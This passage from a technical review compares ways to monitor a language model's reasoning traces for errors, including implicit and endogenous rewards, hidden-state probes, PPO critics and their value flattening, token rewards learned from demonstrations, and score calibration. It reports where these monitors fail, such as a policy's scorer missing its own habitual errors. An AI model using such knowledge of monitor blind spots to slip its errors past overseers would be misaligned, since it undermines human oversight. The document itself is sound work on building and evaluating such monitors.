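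The experiments fit these doubts. On RM-Bench, Li and colleagues' endogenous reward from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct picked the better of two whole answers 70.2% of the time, level with the best trained reward model they compared. It did well on safety (91.2%) and chat (84.7%), but its 56.7% on mathematics was not far above guessing. On ProcessBench, which tests locating errors, Gao and colleagues found that the endogenous reward's F1 was about 30 with every base model.

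### A verdict in the last token

One can also ask a model whether an answer is correct and read the probability of "Yes". With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this method scored 58.5% on the same mathematics pairs, slightly higher than the endogenous reward. LaSeR trains the policy to encode a similar verdict in the probability of a token that it never writes.

Yang and colleagues treat verification as its own small reinforcement-learning problem. Given a question *x* and a finished solution *y*, the policy produces one more token, which earns a reward of 1 if it is the correct verdict. Write *z* for the token that means "right", *R* for the solution's outcome label, and β<sub>v</sub> for the strength of the KL penalty. The formula for the optimal policy then gives

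$$R(x,y) = \beta_v\log\frac{\pi(z\mid x,y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid x,y)} + \beta_v\log Z(x,y).$$

For whole traces, the term with *Z* depends on the question's difficulty, so ordinary log-ratios can't be compared between questions. Here *Z* is a sum over possible verdict tokens, and it is almost exactly 1 if the reference model hardly ever writes *z* after a solution. For an unused special token in the Qwen model, that probability is about e<sup>−23</sup>, or one in ten billion. The last term is then close to zero, and on every question a score of 1 means right and 0 means wrong. With "Yes" as the token, the reference probability can be as high as e<sup>−9</sup>, and the neglected term could reach 0.13 when β<sub>v</sub> = 0.1.

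The reference probability barely varies between solutions, so Yang and colleagues replace its log with a constant, *c* = −23. The score becomes β<sub>v</sub>(log π(*z* | *x*, *y*) − *c*), which takes only one extra token to compute. During reinforcement learning, they add a loss equal to the squared difference between this score and the outcome label. A correct solution should raise the token's probability from e<sup>−23</sup> to e<sup>−13</sup>, or about two in a million. Even after this 22,000-fold increase, the probability is far too small to affect the text the policy generates.

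The formula explains why the token can indicate whether a solution is correct, but the accuracy comes from training on outcome labels. The table shows the average F1 for judging whole solutions on up to five mathematics test sets. F1 here is the harmonic mean of accuracy on correct solutions and accuracy on incorrect ones. The first column is for policies trained with GRPO alone and asked in words to check their own solutions. The other two columns are for judgments of the LaSeR-trained policies' solutions.

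| Policy | Asked in words | Last-token score | Separate 72B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OctoThinker-3B | 51.0 | 72.5 | 77.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.2 | 79.6 | 80.0 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 38.8 | 77.6 | 76.8 |

The two 7-billion-parameter policies judged their own solutions about as well as a separate reward model ten times their size. They also solved slightly more problems than when trained with GRPO alone, so LaSeR largely avoids the trade-off between solving problems and scoring solutions. LaSeR worked less well outside mathematics, where F1 stayed between 65 and 70 during training and the scores of right and wrong solutions overlapped.

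All these results are about whether the answer is right. To look for a wrong step, one could cut the trace after each step, add the end-of-text marker and read the score there. But in training, any response without a correct final answer was labelled 0, even if it had just broken off early. A prefix that stops before the answer might therefore score low just because it is unfinished. Training on prefixes labelled with the trace's outcome, as IPVRM does, might fix this. LaSeR also has to be part of the policy's training, so an overseer can't apply it to a model that someone else has finished training.

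### Probes on hidden states

A probe reads the policy's hidden states but leaves its weights as they are, so it doesn't affect the policy's ability to solve problems.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, probed models that write long traces containing several attempts at an answer. They split each trace where words such as "wait" or "alternatively" signal a new attempt, and used another language model to extract each attempt's answer and check it against the correct one. The probe predicts whether an attempt's answer is right from the last layer's hidden state at the end of that attempt. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the AUC was 0.84 on MATH and 0.67 on logic puzzles. A linear probe was often enough. The probe trained on MATH was less accurate on harder problems, with an AUC of 0.76 on AIME.

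The probe also gave some warning before an answer appeared. On MATH, its accuracy was 79% at the end of an attempt and 14 points lower after the first tenth. But about 77% of the attempts were right, so calling every attempt right would have been nearly as accurate as the probe was at the end. The AUC isn't inflated by the high share of right attempts, but it pools different questions, so some of it may come from recognizing hard questions.

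Xu and colleagues' value probe predicted success from the question alone, using the hidden state before the policy had written anything, with an average AUC of 0.67 over four models and two test sets. Question length gave 0.62 without a probe. By the end of the response the AUC was mostly above 0.8, so the hidden states also contain information about the reasoning. Fewer than 1% of a layer's neurons were enough to make the prediction. Zeroing the top 1% in a single early layer cut one policy's accuracy on MATH from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, while zeroing random neurons barely changed it. Xu and colleagues regard this as preliminary, because the chosen neurons might just have unusually large activations.

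Their second probe comes closer to locating errors. They split traces into paragraphs, computed a Monte Carlo value estimate at each break, and trained the probe to predict the change in value across each paragraph. They call the neurons it relies on "dopamine neurons", after the brain cells that respond when a reward is better or worse than expected. In one example, the activity of such a neuron dropped where the policy made a logical mistake. In the guided search on MATH, this probe reached 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for random picking.

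Xu and colleagues trained and evaluated the probe only on paragraphs where the value changed by more than 0.3. Their evaluation therefore didn't test whether it can pick out the few large drops from the many paragraphs where the value changes little, which is what finding a wrong step requires. The probe is also trained to predict value, so a valid but clumsy paragraph counts as a drop. It takes little compute to run, but its training labels require many sampled continuations.

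*Latent Reward Steering* (Li, Zhu et al., 2026) avoids that sampling by labelling every position in a trace with the trace's outcome. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses hidden states in terms of a few features, to reduce each hidden state of Open-Reasoner-7B to ten numbers. A small network then estimates from these numbers whether the final answer will be right. When its estimate or the policy's confidence in the last token is low, the method nudges the hidden state to raise the estimate. Accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 79.4% to 83.8%. In a matched comparison of 398 traces, 17.3% went from wrong to right and 7.8% from right to wrong.

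If nudging worked because it happened at the right moments, the improvement would be indirect evidence that the learned estimate can locate errors. Nudging at every token did worse, which suggests that timing matters. But the timing also depends on token confidence, so we can't credit the improvement to the estimate alone. Nudging equally often at random moments would be a useful control. Comparing the flagged moments with human labels of the first wrong step would be a more direct test.

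### Correlated blindness

A policy that treats a false claim as true may also give a high score to the step that states it. The same gap in knowledge would then cause the error and keep the score from revealing it. A separate checker can have the same gap, but this problem is especially likely when the score comes from the policy itself.

Even a perfect value estimate drops least at a policy's most habitual errors, because the value beforehand already reflects how likely they are. Suppose a policy makes a certain fatal error 5% of the time at some point and otherwise always succeeds. Its value is 0.95 before that point and 0 after the error, a drop that is easy to see. If another policy makes the same error 95% of the time, its value beforehand is only 0.05, so the error lowers it by just 0.05. An ideal log-ratio would magnify the fall from 0.05 to 0, but learning it would require training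 on enough of the rare successes.

The readings differ in how vulnerable they are to the policy's own false beliefs. Endogenous reward depends on the probabilities the policy assigns, so a common misconception can score well. Li, Xu and colleagues warn that a model trained on its own endogenous reward might reward itself for factual errors that fit its learned patterns. A log-ratio cancels beliefs that the policy shares with its starting model, so a shared misconception scores near zero instead of negative. LaSeR and the probes learn from outside outcome labels, so they can pick up signs of failure that don't appear in the policy's token probabilities. That works only if the hidden states differ between a true belief and an equally confident false one.

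Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide related evidence in *Is PRM Necessary?*, where they prompted models to judge ProcessBench traces. They split the traces by whether the model could solve the problem itself. The table shows how often each model judged correctly.

| Judge | Problems it solved | Problems it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 72.9% | 30.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 77.7% | 61.3% |
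| QwQ-32B | 83.2% | 71.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.9% | 69.4% |

All four models judge worse on problems they can't solve, partly because hard problems are hard both to solve and to judge. DeepSeek-R1's gap shrinks from 12.5 points to 7.5 when only Omni-MATH problems are counted. It still judges correctly on more than two-thirds of the problems it fails to solve, so a model can still find errors in other models' solutions to problems it can't solve itself.

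Judging its own solutions is harder for a model. Feng and colleagues had QwQ-32B write 64 solutions to each of 12 hard competition problems and then judge them. Only 18 of the 768 solutions were right. The model accepted 6 of the 18 right solutions (33%) and 168 of the 750 wrong ones (22%), so its approval was very weak evidence that a solution was right. DeepSeek-R1 did about the same on its own hard problems, accepting 35% of its right solutions and 21% of its wrong ones. These results cover only stated verdicts, and a model's hidden states may contain information that its verdicts don't use.

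There is some evidence that policies hold information about the correctness of their answers that they don't express or act on. In LaSeR, the last-token score was far more accurate than asking the GRPO-trained policies in words whether their answers were right. Zhang and colleagues' probe also separated right from wrong answers that the policy had just written. Stopping the policy once the probe was confident enough cut token use by 24% with almost no loss of accuracy, so the policy had kept writing well after its hidden states indicated a right answer.

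Checking can also be a partly separate process inside a model. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model on CountDown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Disabling as few as three attention heads, components that carry information between tokens, could stop the model from verifying its answers. But a CountDown player can check an answer by comparing it with the target, and a step in the middle of a proof rarely allows such a simple check.

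A direct test of correlated blindness would measure whether a policy's value estimates miss the errors it tends to repeat. For each first wrong step in a set of labelled traces, one would sample the policy many times from the prefix just before that step and count how often the same error recurred. If a probe or log-ratio caught the rare errors but missed the recurring ones, an overseer would need a different checker for the recurring ones.

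## Using the reinforcement-learning critic as the monitor

PPO already trains a network, called the critic, to predict at every token whether the trace will end in a right answer, which is also what researchers trained probes to do. The critic usually starts as a copy of the policy or of a reward model, but it outputs a single number instead of next-token probabilities. An overseer who keeps the critic after training can score a finished trace in one forward pass, without a reference model. Because the critic estimates value itself, it can also show that a question was hard from the start, which a log-ratio cannot do.

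Tests of critics' predictions have mostly been discouraging, although a critic looks like the most natural monitor where one exists. Many policies have no critic because they were trained with GRPO or similar methods, which do without one partly to save memory. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) puts the memory needed to train a 7-billion-parameter critic at 112 gigabytes.

### One target for every prefix

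PPO samples traces from the policy, then uses them to update both the policy and the critic. Write *V̂*(*s<sub>t</sub>*) for the critic's prediction at a prefix and *r<sub>t</sub>* for the reward at that token. The standard recipe, generalized advantage estimation (GAE), starts from the surprise at each token and adds up the later surprises with decreasing weight:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t), \qquad \hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

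The prediction after the end of the trace counts as zero. The policy update uses *Â<sub>t</sub>* as the token's advantage, and the critic's target is *Â<sub>t</sub>* + *V̂*(*s<sub>t</sub>*). If λ = 1 and the only reward is the outcome label *R*, the intermediate predictions cancel. The advantage becomes *R* − *V̂*(*s<sub>t</sub>*) and the target becomes *R*, so for a trace of *T* tokens the critic's loss is

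$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\hat V(s_t) - R\big)^2.$$

Every prefix of a wrong trace therefore gets the target 0, including prefixes that contain only correct steps. As with IPVRM, each label is a noisy, single-sample estimate of the prefix's value. If 100 traces pass through the same prefix and 70 of them succeed, the prediction with the lowest average squared error is 0.70. But few traces share a long prefix, so the critic has to learn from other traces which part of a failed trace caused the failure.

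To use the critic as a monitor, one would compare its predictions before and after each step and flag the first step where the prediction falls by more than a set threshold. With perfect predictions, the change across a step would equal the step's true advantage. Even then, the rule could flag a valid but clumsy step as false, as any rule based on value can.

### Changes in the log-odds of success

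Wang and colleagues derive a formula for how value should change at each token. Let *p*<sub>1</sub> be the probability that the policy writes token *a<sub>t</sub>* next, given that the trace will succeed, and *p*<sub>0</sub> the same probability given that it will fail. Bayes' rule gives

$$V(s_{t+1}) = \frac{V(s_t)\,p_1}{V(s_t)\,p_1 + (1-V(s_t))\,p_0}.$$

Dividing by the matching expression for the probability of failure and taking logs leaves a simple sum:

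$$\log\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1-V(s_{t+1})} - \log\frac{V(s_t)}{1-V(s_t)} = \log\frac{p_1}{p_0}.$$

The left side is the change in the log-odds of success. Suppose a policy has an 80% chance of success, or odds of 4 to 1. If it makes some claim in 2% of the continuations that succeed and 40% of those that fail, making the claim divides the odds by 20, which lowers them to 0.2, a 17% chance.

The log-ratio between a trained policy and its reference model has a similar form. At the ideal optimum with a small β, it equals the log of the ratio of *p*<sub>1</sub> to the token's ordinary probability, both under the reference model. The denominator covers all continuations instead of only the failed ones. The table shows the difference for a single policy.

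| Value before and after | Ideal log-ratio | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 0.90 | −0.10 | −2.40 |
| 0.60 to 0.75 | +0.22 | +0.69 |
| 0.75 to 0.03 | −3.22 | −4.57 |
| 0.05 to 0.005 | −2.30 | −2.35 |

When the value falls from 0.99 to 0.90, the log-ratio is small even though the chance of failure has risen tenfold. Log-odds would make such a step easy to see, which is useful when the policy is usually right. But they also change almost as much when the value falls from 0.05 to 0.005, where the trace was already very likely to fail.

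The formula describes true values, and an overseer doesn't know *p*<sub>1</sub> or *p*<sub>0</sub>. Estimating them directly would take one model of successful continuations and another of failed ones. The overseer can use the critic instead, because the change in the critic's log-odds equals the same quantity wherever its predictions are accurate.

### Tests against sampled continuations

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested the critic of DeepSeekMath 7B, a 2024 model, on MATH problems. They estimated the value of each step by sampling 256 continuations from it, and counted the critic's prediction as correct if it was within 0.05 of that estimate. The critic's accuracy started low and rose gradually to 65% during training. They also sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix and checked whether the critic gave the best one the highest score. For most of training, it did little better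 than the 20% expected from guessing.

Both results can hold because most steps in their traces hardly changed the chance of success. A critic that estimates how hard a question is can be close to the right value at most steps without identifying which step is better. This is also why explained variance, a standard measure of critic quality, was between 0.7 and 0.9 in these runs. Suppose half the questions have values of 0.8 and 1.0 at different points in the trace, and the other half have values of 0 and 0.2. Predicting 0.9 for every step in the first group and 0.1 for every step in the second would explain 94% of the variance, even though the predictions never change within a trace.

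The critic also made larger errors later in the trace. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble the training data, so the critic can rely on memorization, while later steps are too varied for that. If so, the critic would be least reliable on the later steps of a long argument, which are also the hardest for a reviewer to check quickly.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Hista and Numca*, compared a critic with a simpler predictor, the policy's average success rate on the question. They froze a policy with 1.5 billion parameters, trained the critic on its traces, and measured the average error on about 5,000 prefixes from 1,000 mathematics problems. The critic's error was 0.161 on problems it had not seen, compared with 0.164 for the question average. Its error was still 0.152 on its own training data. Each reference value came from only 20 continuations, so sampling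 noise alone could produce an error of up to about 0.09. A better predictor could still reduce the error, but this critic had learned very little beyond the question's difficulty.

Wang and colleagues tested something closer to error localization, which is whether the critic predicts the direction in which value changes. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with PPO and examined it at five points during training. At each point:

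- the policy wrote eight traces for each of the same 64 training questions;
- they marked nine anchor points in each trace, at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of its length;
- they sampled 128 continuations from every anchor, and compared the estimated change in value between neighboring anchors with the change that the critic predicted.

The critic agreed with the Monte Carlo estimates on the direction of change 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last, so reversing all of the last critic's predictions would have made it slightly more accurate. In the trace where the policy wrongly concludes that *x* = 0 is the only solution, the Monte Carlo estimate fell by 0.992 at that line, but the critic predicted a rise of 0.036. A reviewer relying on the critic would have had no reason to check the line.

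The test can miss a fall in value followed by a recovery, because each anchor interval covers a tenth of a trace and may include several steps. It also gives a tiny change the same weight as a fatal error, because it measures only agreement on direction. With 128 continuations per anchor, the standard error of a difference can reach 0.06, so even a perfect critic would disagree with the noisier estimates. But noise is not the main explanation for the disagreement, since in a separate test with a fixed policy, an ordinary critic was right only 51.2% of the time on changes larger than one standard error.

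### Why the predictions stay flat

The missed fall of 0.992 is an example of what Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, call value flattening. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO and sampled between 128 and 256 continuations at each of 19 points in 64 traces. The value estimated from these continuations often changed sharply from one point to the next, while the critic's predictions barely changed. As training went on, the critic's average prediction for a trace became better at separating right traces from wrong ones, but its predictions varied less within each trace, which made them less useful for locating errors.

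Li and colleagues trace part of the problem to the shared target. If *v<sub>t</sub>* is the prediction at token *t* and *v̄* is the average over the trace, the loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = (\bar v - R)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(v_1, \dots, v_T).$$

The last term is the variance of the predictions within the trace, so the loss penalizes any variation. Consider a wrong trace whose true value is 0.9 in the first half and 0.1 in the second. A critic that predicts these values exactly has a loss of 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. A critic that predicts 0.5 throughout has a loss of 0.25, although its predictions contain no information about the error.

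The best possible critic still wouldn't be flat. Nine in ten traces that start with the first half of this one will succeed, so with unlimited data the critic would learn to predict 0.9 at that point. The penalty matters because the data are limited and rarely contain the same prefix twice.

The other cause Li and colleagues identify is the similarity between neighboring prefixes. These differ by one token, so they have similar hidden states and push the critic's weights in similar directions. Thousands of nearly identical updates make the predictions at neighboring tokens more alike. They also found flattening in FrozenLake, a grid game in which an agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. They compared the critic's predictions with known values in this game and found that the predictions became smoother and less accurate as the grid grew.

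Their remedy, SP³O, applies the critic's loss at only three points, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through a trace, with a fourth near the end of long traces. This reduced the critic's squared error against Monte Carlo values by 36%, 11% and 21% at those three points. Average accuracy on seven mathematics tests rose from 37.6% with ordinary PPO to 45.6%. Using fewer points can't fully explain the gain, because three random points gave 36.6%, slightly worse than ordinary PPO, so the spacing seems to matter too.

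### A critic that adds up changes

Wang and colleagues take a different approach, based on their formula for log-odds. An ordinary critic predicts each prefix's value separately. Their cumulative critic, TPPO, outputs a number *f*(*s<sub>i</sub>*) at each position, adds up the numbers so far, and converts the total into a probability with the logistic function:

$$\hat V(s_t) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t} f(s_i)\Big).$$

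The first number represents the log-odds at the start, and each later one represents a change. The targets are the same outcome labels as before, with a cross-entropy loss at every prefix. The gradient for the number at position *i* is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=i}^{T}\big(\hat V(s_t) - R\big),$$

so each change learns from all the predictions that come after it. Any sequence of values between 0 and 1 can take this form, so the design doesn't rule out flat predictions or guarantee that the numbers match the true log-odds changes. It only alters what the network finds easy to learn.

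To isolate the effect of the design, Wang and colleagues trained three critics alongside the same fixed policy. The table shows how often each predicted the correct direction of change.

| Critic and loss | All nonzero changes | Changes above one standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, squared error | 50.51% | 51.19% |
| Ordinary, cross-entropy | 50.70% | 51.14% |
| Cumulative, cross-entropy | 52.71% | 53.94% |

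The 95% confidence interval for the cumulative critic's accuracy on all changes is 51.67% to 53.77%, so it has learned something about direction. But it gets only about two more changes right per 100 than the ordinary critic. When the policy and critic trained together, the cumulative critic's lead over ordinary PPO was larger, between 3.9 and 6.8 points at the last four checkpoints, partly because the ordinary critic was getting worse. Neither result would justify showing a reviewer the steps that the cumulative critic flags.

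### Better training without localization

The same critics were far more useful for training. In Wang and colleagues' main comparison, ordinary PPO raised Qwen3-8B-Base's score on seven mathematics tests from 23.1% to 37.5%, even though its critic predicted the direction of change no better than chance. Training with the cumulative critic raised the score to 45.9%.

A critic can help because the policy update multiplies each token's gradient by *R* − *V̂*(*s<sub>t</sub>*). Subtracting a prediction that depends only on the prefix doesn't change the update on average, but a good prediction makes it less noisy. If the policy solves one question 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, a right answer should get a weight of about +0.1 on the first and about +0.9 on the second. To produce these weights, the critic has to estimate how hard each question is, but not which steps in the answer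 mattered. GRPO gets a similar baseline by averaging the rewards of several attempts at the same question, and reached 38.5% in the same comparison, one point above PPO.

The reason the cumulative critic helped so much more is less clear. Wang and colleagues report that the sign of its advantages agreed with the Monte Carlo reference 15 to 20 points more often than PPO's at the last four checkpoints. The logistic function, rather than better credit for individual tokens, may account for a large part of this difference. When *R* is 1, any prediction below 1 gives a positive advantage, and when *R* is 0, any prediction above 0 gives a negative one. A cumulative critic's predictions are always between 0 and 1, so its sign can be wrong only where the reference advantage is zero. An ordinary critic trained with squared error can predict 1.1 or −0.1 and get the sign wrong. Giving the ordinary critic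 a logistic output and cross-entropy loss improved training, but not as much as using the cumulative critic.

A rise in the policy's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that its critic can locate errors. Showing that it can requires a separate test of how the critic's value estimates change within a trace.

### Pretraining and other repairs

An earlier paper, *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025), attributes PPO's tendency to fail on long traces to two problems with the critic. A critic that starts as a reward model makes biased predictions at first, and the signal it gets from the final reward fades over long traces when λ is below 1. With λ = 0.95, the final reward gets only 0.6% of the weight in the critic's target for a token 100 places earlier. The paper's method, VC-PPO, trains the critic to predict the initial policy's returns before the policy starts to change. It also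 uses separate values of λ for the critic and the policy, so the critic can learn from the full outcome while the policy gets updates with less noise.

*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) builds on this method. According to the survey *Reinforced MLLM* (2025), it adjusts λ to the length of the trace, since a setting that suits a short answer may be wrong for a long one. With Qwen2.5-32B, VAPO beat GRPO and its variant DAPO on AIME 2024. But in Wang and colleagues' comparison, VAPO scored lower than PPO with the 4-billion-parameter model (32.0% against 34.6%) and about the same with the 8-billion-parameter one (37.6% against 37.5%).

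These accuracies are for final answers, and other experiments suggest that pretraining the critic is not enough for it to locate errors. Li and colleagues trained their PPO critic alone for 20 batches before updating the policy, and its predictions still flattened. Chen and colleagues froze the policy, as did Wang and colleagues in their controlled test, so the critic never had to keep up with a changing policy. Chen's critic still barely improved on the question average, and Wang's barely beat a coin toss.

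More recent work changes other parts of the critic. *Start Classifying* (2026) replaces the single predicted number with a classification target and also pretrains the critic. *S3AC* (2026) describes methods that combine several critics or use explained variance to decide when to rely on a critic. Explained variance would be a weak safeguard for a monitor, because it was high for Kazemnejad and colleagues' critic.

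Chen and colleagues estimate value without a critic, using other traces for the same question. Their method, Hista, finds prefixes with similar hidden states and averages the outcomes of the traces they come from, giving closer matches more weight. The table shows Hista's average error with a 3-billion-parameter policy and 40 traces per question. The critic's errors were measured on data it had trained on, so they understate its error on new data.

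| Problems | Question average | PPO critic | Hista |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with many numbers | 0.175 | 0.159 | 0.142 |
| General mathematics | 0.208 | 0.187 | 0.145 |
| Science | 0.215 | 0.198 | 0.173 |
| General questions | 0.202 | 0.185 | 0.157 |
| Programming | 0.157 | 0.144 | 0.119 |

Hista is more accurate than the critic in every domain, and about as accurate as averaging the outcomes of two fresh continuations from each prefix. This suggests that the policy's hidden states contain information about value that the critic fails to learn. But the errors measure the accuracy of each prediction separately, so they don't show whether Hista's estimate falls at the step containing the mistake. An overseer would also need other attempts at the same question, which a deployed policy usually doesn't produce.

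### Token rewards learned from demonstrations

A different kind of token scorer has done much better at finding errors, though on an easier test. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train a classifier to score each token from the text up to that point. They also call it a critic, but it doesn't predict the policy's chance of success. It learns to separate two sets of traces:

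- The positive set contains expert demonstrations and the policy's traces that reach the same answer as the expert.
- The negative set contains the policy's traces with a different answer and copies of expert traces with errors inserted.

Each token's reward is the log-odds that it belongs to the positive set. Fanconi and colleagues train one version on every token and another on every fifteenth token.

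To test localization, they took correctly answered GSM8K traces and made one change to the reasoning in each, such as swapping an operator or altering a number, but left the final answer unchanged. They predicted that the error was at the token with the largest fall in reward. The table shows how often this was close enough to the altered token, with the chance rate in brackets.

| Base model | Every token, within 1 | Every token, within 7 | Every fifteenth token, within 7 |
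|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.6% (11.4%) | 54.9% (31.3%) | 65.5% (52.3%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.8% (12.1%) | 80.6% (33.1%) | 86.1% (56.0%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.0% (11.7%) | 70.3% (31.8%) | 78.9% (52.9%) |

The highest accuracy, 86.1%, is weaker evidence than the results within one token, because guessing would achieve 56%. Within one token, the Llama scorer is 65.8% accurate, more than five times chance.

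This classifier has the same shared-label problem as a PPO critic. When Fanconi and colleagues train it on every token, they label all the tokens of a corrupted trace negative, including those before the error. But the original expert trace is in the positive set, so the text before the error appears with both labels, and only the text from the error onward is consistently negative. These matched pairs probably explain much of the difference, since ordinary PPO data rarely contain two traces that are identical until one goes wrong.

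The pairs also make the test easy because, for GSM8K, the training corruptions flip operators and alter numbers, the same kinds of error that the test inserts. A policy's own mistakes are usually more plausible, and they affect the lines that follow. Every test trace contains exactly one error, so the test can't measure how often the scorer would flag a sound trace. Fanconi and colleagues show one natural example, in which the reward falls sharply at "12 − 2/3(12) = 4". The arithmetic is correct, so the scorer must have picked up something other than a miscalculation, such as a misreading of the question. Running this scorer and a PPO critic on human-labelled traces such as those in ProcessBench would show whether the advantage holds for natural errors.

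Fanconi and colleagues' training results also show that a reward's ability to locate errors can differ from its usefulness in training, but the mismatch is the reverse of PPO's. With Qwen2.5-7B, the per-token reward located nearly half the inserted errors to within one token, but a policy trained on it solved only 38.4% of GSM8K problems, compared with 85.8% for a policy trained on a reward given only at the last token. They attribute this to the per-token reward's instability, because each misjudged token adds noise to training.

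## Calibration, false alarms and competing checkers

A monitor can display a number as well as flag a step, and a reviewer who sees 0.8 beside a line of reasoning will probably read it as an 80% chance of something. That reading is right only if the score is calibrated. A score *v̂* is calibrated for an event if, for every number *c*,

$$\Pr[\text{event}\mid\hat v = c] = c,$$

so the event occurs for 80% of the prefixes that score 0.8. Calibration is separate from ranking. Squaring every score of a calibrated monitor would leave the prefixes in the same order, but a correct 0.8 would become 0.64.

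### Measuring calibration

Finite data can't show whether the equation holds at every *c*, so the usual method sorts the scores into bins. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, use the expected calibration error (ECE):

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\bar v_b - \bar y_b\big|,$$

where *n<sub>b</sub>* of the *N* prefixes fall in bin *b*, *v̄<sub>b</sub>* is their average score and *ȳ<sub>b</sub>* is how often the event occurred. Suppose 500 prefixes average 0.9 and succeed 70% of the time, 300 average 0.5 and succeed 40% of the time, and 200 average 0.1 and succeed 10% of the time. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.13.

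A low ECE doesn't make a score useful. If 60% of all prefixes succeed, a monitor that always shows 0.6 has an ECE of zero and can't distinguish any prefix from another. The Brier score, the average squared difference between score and result, does penalize such a monitor. But it rarely reaches zero, even for perfect predictions. If a prefix succeeds with probability *p* and the result is the share of *K* continuations that succeed, its expected Brier score is

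$$(\hat v - p)^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{K}.$$

If a prefix's true success probability *p* is 0.5 and only one continuation is sampled, even a perfect prediction has a Brier score of 0.25. Brier scores are therefore comparable only when they are computed on the same prefixes with the same number of continuations, *K*.

The outcome to calibrate a score against depends on what the reviewer wants to know. Reviewers can use Monte Carlo estimates to test calibration for value, the probability that the final answer will be correct, and human step labels to test calibration for soundness, the probability that the reasoning so far is sound. After the false claim "four 25s make 110" in the earlier multiplication trace, a perfect value estimate is 0.45, but the probability that the reasoning is sound is 0. No score can be calibrated for both on such prefixes, so a display should label which probability it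 shows.

A team can test calibration for value without sampling extra continuations. It can compute the expected calibration error (ECE) from the traces' own outcome labels, because the noise in single outcomes averages out within a bin. It must keep all the traces instead of a balanced selection, and it needs many of them because all the prefixes of one trace share a label. Testing calibration for soundness, however, requires people to label steps.

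### Why a raw implicit score is not a probability

The logistic function turns any log-ratio score into a number between 0 and 1, but several features of training keep that number from being the probability that a trace is right. One is the balance of the training data. Gao and colleagues kept one right and one wrong solution per question, so half of their labels are "right" however often the policy succeeds. Suppose a scorer fitted to balanced data gives a trace 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. If the deployed policy is right only 10% of the time, Bayes' rule divides those odds by 9, giving a probability of 0.31. If the policy is right 95% of the time, the rule multiplies the original odds by 19, giving 0.99.

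The log-ratio always starts at zero, and pairing solutions in this way also makes the question useless for predicting the label. Training therefore doesn't reward the scorer for learning which questions are hard. Gao and colleagues write that their prefix score could be read as a probability of success in an ideal case where the traces come unfiltered from the policy and the loss has no margin, but their actual training meets neither condition.

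The continuing policy matters too. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split a scorer's error into two parts. If π<sub>1</sub> is the policy behind the training labels and π<sub>2</sub> is the deployed one, then

$$\hat v - V^{\pi_2} = (\hat v - V^{\pi_1}) + (V^{\pi_1} - V^{\pi_2}).$$

Suppose a scorer gives a prefix 0.85, the labelling policy succeeds from that prefix 80% of the time, and the deployed policy succeeds 50% of the time. Of the 0.35 error, 0.05 is the scorer's error in predicting its labels. The other 0.30 is the gap between the two policies' success rates, so more data from the same labelling policy would not reduce it.

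Qiao and colleagues measured both parts with an explicit PRM for problems that include images. When the labelling policy also wrote the continuations, the PRM's errors centred on zero for familiar kinds of problem and were much larger for a geometry dataset left out of training. When a weaker policy wrote them, the PRM's scores were too high on average, especially on unfamiliar problems. A log-ratio score could instead be too low, because an ideal log-ratio tracks the value of the reference model, which the deployed policy usually outperforms.

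Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, propose a score that has a probabilistic meaning from the start. Their model predicts *h<sub>t</sub>*, the chance that step *t* is the first to put the trace in a state from which it can't reach the right answer, given that no earlier step has. The chance that this happens at step *t* is then

$$p_t = h_t\prod_{k<t}(1-h_k).$$

If *h* is 0.05, 0.10 and 0.60 for three steps, the first failure is at step 1 with probability 0.05, at step 2 with probability 0.095 and at step 3 with probability 0.513, which leaves 0.342 for no failure. A reviewer could use these probabilities directly. When Zhang, Shan and colleagues pooled solutions to different questions and ranked them all by score, correct solutions were more concentrated near the top than when an implicit PRM supplied the scores. But their step labels come from Monte Carlo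 sampling, so "failure" means that the policy has lost its chance of success, and a false step that the policy later corrects doesn't count.

### Overconfidence and recalibration

Even scorers designed to output probabilities are often badly calibrated. Park and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a strong explicit PRM, on prefixes written by six policies. They compared its scores with Monte Carlo estimates before and after recalibrating the PRM. The table shows the ECE for four of the policies.

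| Policy | MATH, before | MATH, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 0.078 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

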